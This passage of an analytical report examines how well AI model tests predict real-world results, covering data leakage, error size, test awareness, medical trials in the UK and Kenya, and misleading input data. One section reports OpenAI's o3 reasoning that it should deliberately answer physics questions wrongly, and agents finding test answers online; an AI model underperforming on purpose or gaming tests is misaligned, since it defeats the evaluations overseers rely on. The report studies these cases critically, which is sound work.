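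Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Claude's training data ran until June 2026, so it could have included some outcomes that GPT-5.5's did not. Claude led GPT-5.5 by only 0.01 on those trials, but by 0.24 on trials that ended too late to be in either model's training data. Memorisation would have made the lead larger on the earlier trials, though the later group contains only 43 trials. The new trials may also have been harder to predict, because Fezzi selected them differently.

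*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a common test for leakage, checking whether a model's accuracy falls after its training cutoff, can mislead. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after training ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and this information goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training data could not have included the answers.

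They also show why a little leakage can matter a lot. Suppose a leak moves a forecast part of the way from an honest estimate towards the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the strength of the leak, from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast without the leak is 40% and the event happens, the squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70% and cuts the error to 0.09. A half-strength leak therefore removes three-quarters of the error, and a leak with w = 0.3 removes 51%.

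The effect also depends on the task. Remembering the answer helps most where the evidence available beforehand is least useful. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) estimated the benefit from remembered information at 0.002 for legal outcomes, 0.080 for basketball players' salaries and 0.102 for stocks.

Leakage can also happen during the test. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that a system that searches the web may retrieve a page updated after the forecast date. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have also found test answers online. Researchers could detect this by checking a log of the agent's searches, but not from the final score alone.

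Posner and Saran checked for leakage by asking GPT-5 where their case materials came from, and it couldn't identify the original study. It also couldn't continue the text of a 2019 court decision that struck down the Kansas cap. These results make word-for-word memorisation less likely, but a model can learn something useful from a text without being able to identify or reproduce it.

### How large are the errors, and do they repeat?

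A pass rate does not distinguish a slightly wrong answer from a disastrous one. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics contest. The task was to write a program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 simulated datasets, where the organisers knew the true effect. The researchers gave the model the same prompt 20 times.

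Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight performed about as well as the average human entries, and none matched the best. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. The programs also contained subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the least reliable estimates.

No single average describes these results well. Counting only whether the program ran gives a success rate of 85%. The average error of the 17 that ran was about 19 billion standard deviations, which is far from the error of most of them. A deployer would want to know how often the model fails, how badly, and whether anyone would notice. Anyone who looked at the result would notice an error of 100 billion standard deviations, but could easily miss a modest one. Newer models have replaced this one, so the failure rates are out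 of date, but a single run of a newer model would not show whether it has the same problem.

Some benchmarks measure consistency by requiring an agent to succeed on several attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed on all five attempts only 59% of the time.

Reporting only the total score can also hide variation. If one answer improves by 20 points and another gets worse by 20, the average stays the same. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions in 32 pairings of models and benchmarks. In a typical pairing, the overall score moved by less than one percentage point, while the scores of individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. So even when the overall score is stable, irrelevant text could change the result for an individual applicant or patient.

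A ranking score can also miss errors in the probabilities themselves. In Fezzi's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked the original cancer trials better than chance, but it gave 85% of them a probability of 0% or 100%. Its probabilities had larger squared errors than a forecast that gave every trial the same historical completion rate.

Poor scoring can also hide how serious an agent's errors are. Kirgis and colleagues describe customer service agents that refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount, which a pass/fail score would treat like any other failure. Tests can also underestimate a system. Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in a test of airline customer service had lowered the measured rate of success on all five attempts by nearly 50%. Reading the logs can therefore show that a score is too high or too low.

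### Does the model behave differently in a test?

A model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. This would undermine the case-mix formula, because the model might detect a test in every test case but in few or no real ones. If a model followed a hospital's rules 99% of the time when it detected a test and 90% of the time otherwise, a detectable test would give a result of 99% however many cases it included.

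In reasoning first published in 2025 and cited by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model inferred that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its score in that second case would be the same if it had never considered underperforming, so only its reasoning showed that it had.

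Here o3's reaction to the test would make it look less capable than it was. A model could also make itself look better, for instance by being more careful or obedient than usual. These examples show that a model can take the test into account, but not how often this happens or how much it changes results in medicine, law or finance. Reading a model's reasoning helps, though the model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

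As a more direct check, Posner and Saran reran their experiment after telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and prompting it to consider sympathy directly. It still followed the law every time. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5 may have recognised the case as a test from the start, in which case telling it would change nothing. A better comparison would use real cases and test cases of the same type, with the same format and instructions, so that the model has as few clues as possible about which cases are real.

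## What happened when patients and clinicians used models that did well in tests?

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. When researchers tested models alone on difficult cases, the models often beat doctors. But when members of the public used chatbots to work out what was wrong with an imagined patient, they did worse than people who relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. In Kenyan clinics, a model improved clinicians' notes and plans but did not clearly benefit patients.

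### Models alone on hard cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model act as a panel of doctors that proposes diagnoses and chooses which questions and tests would help most. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case and must ask a second language model, called the gatekeeper, for everything else. The gatekeeper reveals a finding only in answer to a direct question. The researchers score the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

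In the version published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, while physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

This is a more realistic test than an exam question, because the system has to work out what to ask. But the gatekeeper can look up the answer in a case file, while a real patient may forget, misunderstand the question or leave things out. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. But a Korean news report, Park's *Better than a doctor* (2026), cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams.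 EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would fare any better. Microsoft is turning to real patients in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same hospital had already tested OpenAI's o1-preview on real records from 76 emergency room cases (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, *Science*, April 2026). The model gave a diagnosis at triage on arrival, at first contact with a physician, and at admission to a ward or intensive care (Harvard Magazine, *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*). Two senior physicians also diagnosed the patients, and two others graded all the answers without knowing which came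 from the model (Fortune, 2026).

At triage, when the least information is available, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. There were only 76 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's figure is wide, from about 56% to 77%. In one case, the model suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms, and Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that this was right.

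These patients had already been treated, so the model's answers affected nobody's care. Its accuracy also depended partly on what hospital staff had asked and recorded, because it worked from their notes. Brodeur warned that a model could find the right diagnosis and still "suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm", as eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reported. The researchers presented their results as a reason to run trials with patients.

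### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when people with no medical training ask language models for help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors all agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, choosing from self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

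The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in up to two scenarios each. They randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Everyone chose a level of care and named the conditions that led to that choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

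The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these results with what the models told the participants.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | With a user: mentioned a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

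The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, whichever model they used.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that a patient most needs to rule out.

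Chatbots made no significant difference to the level of care people chose. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. But GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions, so a deployer that judged the system by user satisfaction would have missed the problem.

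### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the scenario directly, but only about 69% of the time when a user described it. Users included a relevant condition in their final answer less than 35% of the time, so many of them received a correct suggestion and did not use it. This second drop was larger than the first.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors are trained to ask about these details because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

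The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model told a user in Britain to call an incomplete US phone number and also recommended Australia's emergency number.

In the most worrying example, two people were given the headache scenario, which describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received the correct advice, to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistent advice in response to near-identical messages. However, only one of the users mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is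 an important warning sign. A doctor would have asked the other user about this, so the lack of a follow-up question may have mattered as much as the model's sensitivity to wording.

Even when a model had good information, users still faced a difficult choice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad. Two users said their choice depended partly on how human the model seemed, for example that it "seemed pretty confident".

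The scoring may exaggerate the gap a little. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so a model that listed several had more chances to be correct than a person who listed one. The scoring rule does not explain why the control group beat the chatbot users, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

### Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict this

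Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues collected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's exam score with its users' results. The exam scores were nearly always higher than the users' scores and largely unrelated to them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

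An exam question avoids both problems that arose in the conversations. The examiner has already chosen the relevant facts and described them clearly, and nobody has to understand the answer and act on it.

Simulated patients are meant to fill this gap. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, told it to use everyday language and short messages, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

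A simulation could overestimate everyone's performance and still be useful if it showed which scenarios people struggle with. The researchers measured how much human scores rose from one scenario to another when simulated scores rose. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored ten points higher on scenarios where simulated patients did, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to replace human users with simulated ones. MAI-DxO's results have a similar weakness, because another model supplied the answers that a patient or laboratory would normally give.

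The human participants were also only pretending to be ill, and each received £2.25 for taking part. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. The conditions were common, so people may recognise them without help, and the NHS website is a good alternative to a chatbot. People with a rare disease, or with no trustworthy website in their language, might gain more from a chatbot. The study is strong evidence that a model's high score when tested alone does not guarantee good decisions by its users, but it does not measure the effect of chatbots on people's health.

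### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tried to avoid both kinds of loss by having a model read the medical record directly and interrupt the clinician when it found an error.

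Clinical officers, who complete a three-year course instead of a medical degree, provide most of Penda's care. In February 2024, Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult, which offered advice when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it so that GPT-4o checked the record each time the clinician finished an important part, such as the diagnosis or prescription. A green mark meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant optional advice, and a red alert stayed on the screen until the clinician acknowledged it.

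From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, it checked their live cases but showed them nothing, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits from this period.

At first, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. The tool's responses had also slowed as more clinicians used it at once. Penda cut the average wait to under three seconds, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

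To measure errors, 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, after the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 50% with it.

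These results call for caution. The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. In calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

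### The randomised trial

Korom and Kiptinness then joined other researchers in a trial to find out whether patients benefited. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the study. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

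The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure, without knowing which group the patient was in.

The panel also reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the clinicians with AI Consult. Their odds of a better rating were 1.74 times those of the control group for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. Yet treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

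After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in favour of AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, including no effect.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in different directions

The raw percentages make AI Consult look slightly harmful, but the adjusted odds ratio makes it look helpful. News coverage reflected both. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages, 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Their readers would have come away with opposite ideas of the direction of the effect, although both articles said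 the difference was not statistically significant.

The likely explanation is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%, respectively. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, such as sicker patients, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse.

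An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis largely avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

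Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, so this explanation is an inference, but their results by clinic support it. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each was very uncertain. Random assignment did not prevent the imbalance because the researchers assigned 103 clinicians rather than thousands of patients, and groups that small can easily end up spread differently across clinics by chance.

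The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison and was the trial's main analysis, but it does not prove a 23% reduction. A deployer can reasonably conclude that the tool more likely helped than harmed these patients, though the trial did not establish either.

### What clinicians did with the alerts

The expert panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases.

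These figures imply that clinicians often rejected or only partly followed good advice. They fully followed the advice in 195 cases and did not in 805. Even if the panel had objected to all 195, at least 521 of the 805 decisions not to follow the advice fully would still have been unjustified.

Clinicians sometimes have good reasons to disagree with an alert. They have seen the patient, while the model and the panel have only the record. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that the tool flagged injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Timing was also a problem in early tests of AI Consult, when some alerts arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient and it was awkward to change. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

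The earlier study suggests that clinicians respond to more alerts when their managers actively encourage them to. In that study's first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. The trial introduced no extra incentives to use the tool because it aimed to measure the effect in routine care. A clinic that buys the same software without the coaching should therefore not expect the results of the 2025 study.

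The trial may also have understated the benefit. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in its control group had probably used AI Consult before. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% as users learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If clinicians in the control group kept avoiding those mistakes without the tool, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

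### Why better decisions may not show up in patients' health

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning might change patients' outcomes very little in this setting. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so they had less room to improve.

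Some benefits would also not show up within 14 days. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed the defect, the boy's cold would probably still have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit might have counted as a success in the trial.

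Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that people judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. A tool that prevents unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions could therefore look worse if return visits are used as an outcome.

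### What the trial was able to detect

The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for a tool that gives advice. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or roughly a drop from 2.0% to 1.5%.

The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

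Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if the effect is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The trial analysed about 4,700 patients per group. The formula requires only about 2,300 per group to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, because halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

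Clustering raises these numbers further, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Ninety patients of one clinician therefore provide less information than 90 patients of 90 clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that this would require 1.5 times as many patients. On that assumption, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 16,200 patients per group, or more than 32,000 in total. The actual trial had about a one in three chance of detecting such a fall, so a non-significant result was likely even if AI Consult prevented a quarter of treatment failures.

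Rarer outcomes need even larger trials. Only 31 patients in the main analysis died or went to hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR it would take about 139,000. The panel attributed no serious harm to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily include no cases of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

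A clinic may have to decide whether to use AI Consult before anyone runs such a trial. The tool cost about $0.04 per patient in model fees, and clinicians who had it spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the model fees would be $8 per failure prevented. That figure excludes software, training and staff time, and the benefit is unproven, but with fees this low, even a small chance of a real benefit could justify using the tool.

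### Did the trials test models that were too old?

Both the UK experiment and the Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published it 16 months later. Sellers of newer systems can object that the results describe products few people would now choose. The researchers partly agree. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

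The researchers argue that medical knowledge was not the main problem. In the UK experiment, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so perfect knowledge could raise that figure by only five percentage points. In Kenya, the panel approved of 92% of the advice it reviewed, but clinicians often failed to act on it. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

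The reply is weaker for other parts of the results. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, so a better model could improve on this considerably. Newer models may also be better at the tasks where the conversations failed, which were asking about missing symptoms and explaining which of several conditions is most likely. In Kenya, a stronger model might notice errors that GPT-4o missed. In three of the safety reports from the 2025 study, AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer alternative.

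Organizations also do not always deploy the strongest model. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because clinicians needed an answer within seconds, while the patient was still there.

So the objection is a good reason to repeat the studies, but not evidence that newer models help. Repeating the UK experiment would be fairly easy, since the researchers collected all the responses in under eight weeks and paid the 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total. A developer could run a test like this before each major release. Trials that measure patients' health take longer and cost far more, so newer models will usually be available by the time the results are published.

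### Few medical AI products have outcome trials

The Penda trial is unusual because it measured what happened to patients. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Most of the devices are not language models, and many analyse medical images. Only 34 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Three devices, or 0.2%, had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

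The search covered only one US trial registry and one database of publications, so it could have missed some studies. The Penda trial is in the Pan-African registry. But even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still lack such evidence. Lunde attributes the lack of evidence partly to misaligned financial incentives, the logistical difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and a regulatory route that lets a developer rely on similarity to an earlier device.

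Regulatory clearance and evidence of benefit are largely separate. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the tool reached patients without clearance as a medical device. Yet researchers have tested its effects on patients more thoroughly than those of nearly all devices on the FDA's list.

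## How do poor or misleading data change the decision?

AI Consult could check only what Kenyan clinicians had typed into the record. Any model that works from a file has the same limit, and the file can lead it to a wrong decision in four ways. A loan application, for example, may omit some of the applicant's debts, give the wrong income, or contain an irrelevant detail, such as an anxious tone, that sways the model. Or every entry may be accurate but measure the wrong thing, for instance if the bank knows how past loans turned out only for the people it approved.

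Researchers can study how missing, wrong or irrelevant details affect a decision by editing a file and running the model again. They will find it harder to discover that accurate records measure the wrong thing, because a model can score well on any test that uses the same records.

### Missing facts

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 469 medical benchmark cases and asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, for a diagnosis. Removing the laboratory results cut its accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and removing the scans cut it by 16.6. Removing either the symptoms or the physical examination lowered it by about 7 points. Benchmark cases often include a test result because it settles the diagnosis, so accuracy could fall less in a clinic.

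Newer models can also respond as if missing data were present. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models with questions about images but left out the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, without mentioning that the image was missing. If a scan failed to upload, a doctor could get a fluent report on a scan that the model never received.

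A model may score well on a test without relying on the data it is given. *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, a stress test published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, found that leading models could guess the right answer even without key inputs. They must have used other clues, such as the wording of the question or the list of possible answers, and a real patient's file may not contain those clues.

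A second model that checks the file may not catch missing information. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that check AI-written clinical notes tend to overlook omissions. If a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, every statement in it can still be true, and a model that relies on the note may recommend penicillin.

### Wrong and contradictory facts

Language models can often work out what a misspelt word means, but they usually can't spot a wrong digit from the number alone. Suppose a clerk enters a loan applicant's monthly income as $50,000 instead of $5,000. The debt-to-income ratio falls from 43% to 4.3%, and the loan looks very safe. The model could catch the mistake from a payslip in the same file, but only if it gave the payslip more weight than the form.

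Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied how models weigh conflicting sources. They tested three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, all from 2025 or early 2026. They showed each model a workplace message thread in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then asked the model for its own estimate.

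The researchers varied how an analyst, one of the sources, presented a figure. The analyst either stated it without support or described a sound method, sometimes adding statistics. Some of these statistics were impossible. In the customer retention scenario, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide.

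To measure the analyst's pull on the answer, the researchers calculated

pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Pull measures how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources' figure (0) to the analyst's (1). In one thread, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the narrow interval was suspicious but still settled on 52% to 55%, a pull of 0.82 to 0.91.

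When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the analyst's average pull on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. A bare claim, or one with technical jargon that did not fit the task, had little influence on any of the models.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models respond to how methodical a source sounds, not to whether its numbers make sense. Their results for individual scenarios appear more mixed. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 identified the flaw when it reviewed the analyst's claim alone, and the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimates, where an equal share would be 25%.

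| Scenario | Flaw identified in the claim alone | Influence: method only | Influence: method and valid statistics | Influence: method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention scenario, the analyst had no more influence when citing impossible statistics than when only describing the method. In the advertising scenario, the impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence, but Opus rarely found the flaw even when it reviewed the claim by itself. The prevalence scenario is the most worrying, because Opus could find the flaw and still gave the analyst more weight than when the statistics were valid.

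The researchers also tried a prompt that listed the exact statistical checks to make. It helped Opus and GPT-5.4 considerably. The pull of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for Opus and from 0.48 to 0.26 for GPT-5.4, while the pull of valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.50 and from 0.58 to 0.54. The researchers say the prompt produced blanket scepticism, because several models also came to trust valid statistics less, but these two models lost much more trust in the impossible ones. Qwen and OLMo came to trust both kinds more. A deployer usually can't name the error in advance as this prompt did, but an ordinary program can check every confidence interval against its sample size.

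A confident opinion in the file can also mislead a model. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the prompt contained an outside opinion in assertive language. Llama 3 8B was less sensitive to an assertive tone but more easily swayed by an expert's opinion. If a referring doctor writes "this is clearly a migraine", a model could therefore miss the correct diagnosis, even if the symptoms in the letter point to something else. These are small or older models, and newer ones may be less affected.

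### Irrelevant details

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' descriptions while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the tone more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant and anxious. Five models and ten physicians then judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version.

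On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The emotional rewrites lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never fell by more than 3.6 points, although it started lowest. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. So a patient who describes a rash vividly may get a referral that a calmer patient with the same rash would not get.

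A rewrite may accidentally change the medical facts, in which case the recommendation should change too. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o lost only 3.6 points on average across all the rewrites, but Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.3 points on whether the patient needed to see a clinician, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 19.5 on tests and referrals. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but this is little evidence that they are consistent, because the researchers had selected cases where their majority answer did not change.

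*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found the same contrast between models and physicians a year earlier. The *Nature Medicine* stress test found that slight changes to a prompt could confuse leading models. The five models in *Sense and Sensitivity* date from 2024 and 2025, so its figures may overstate the problem for current models.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

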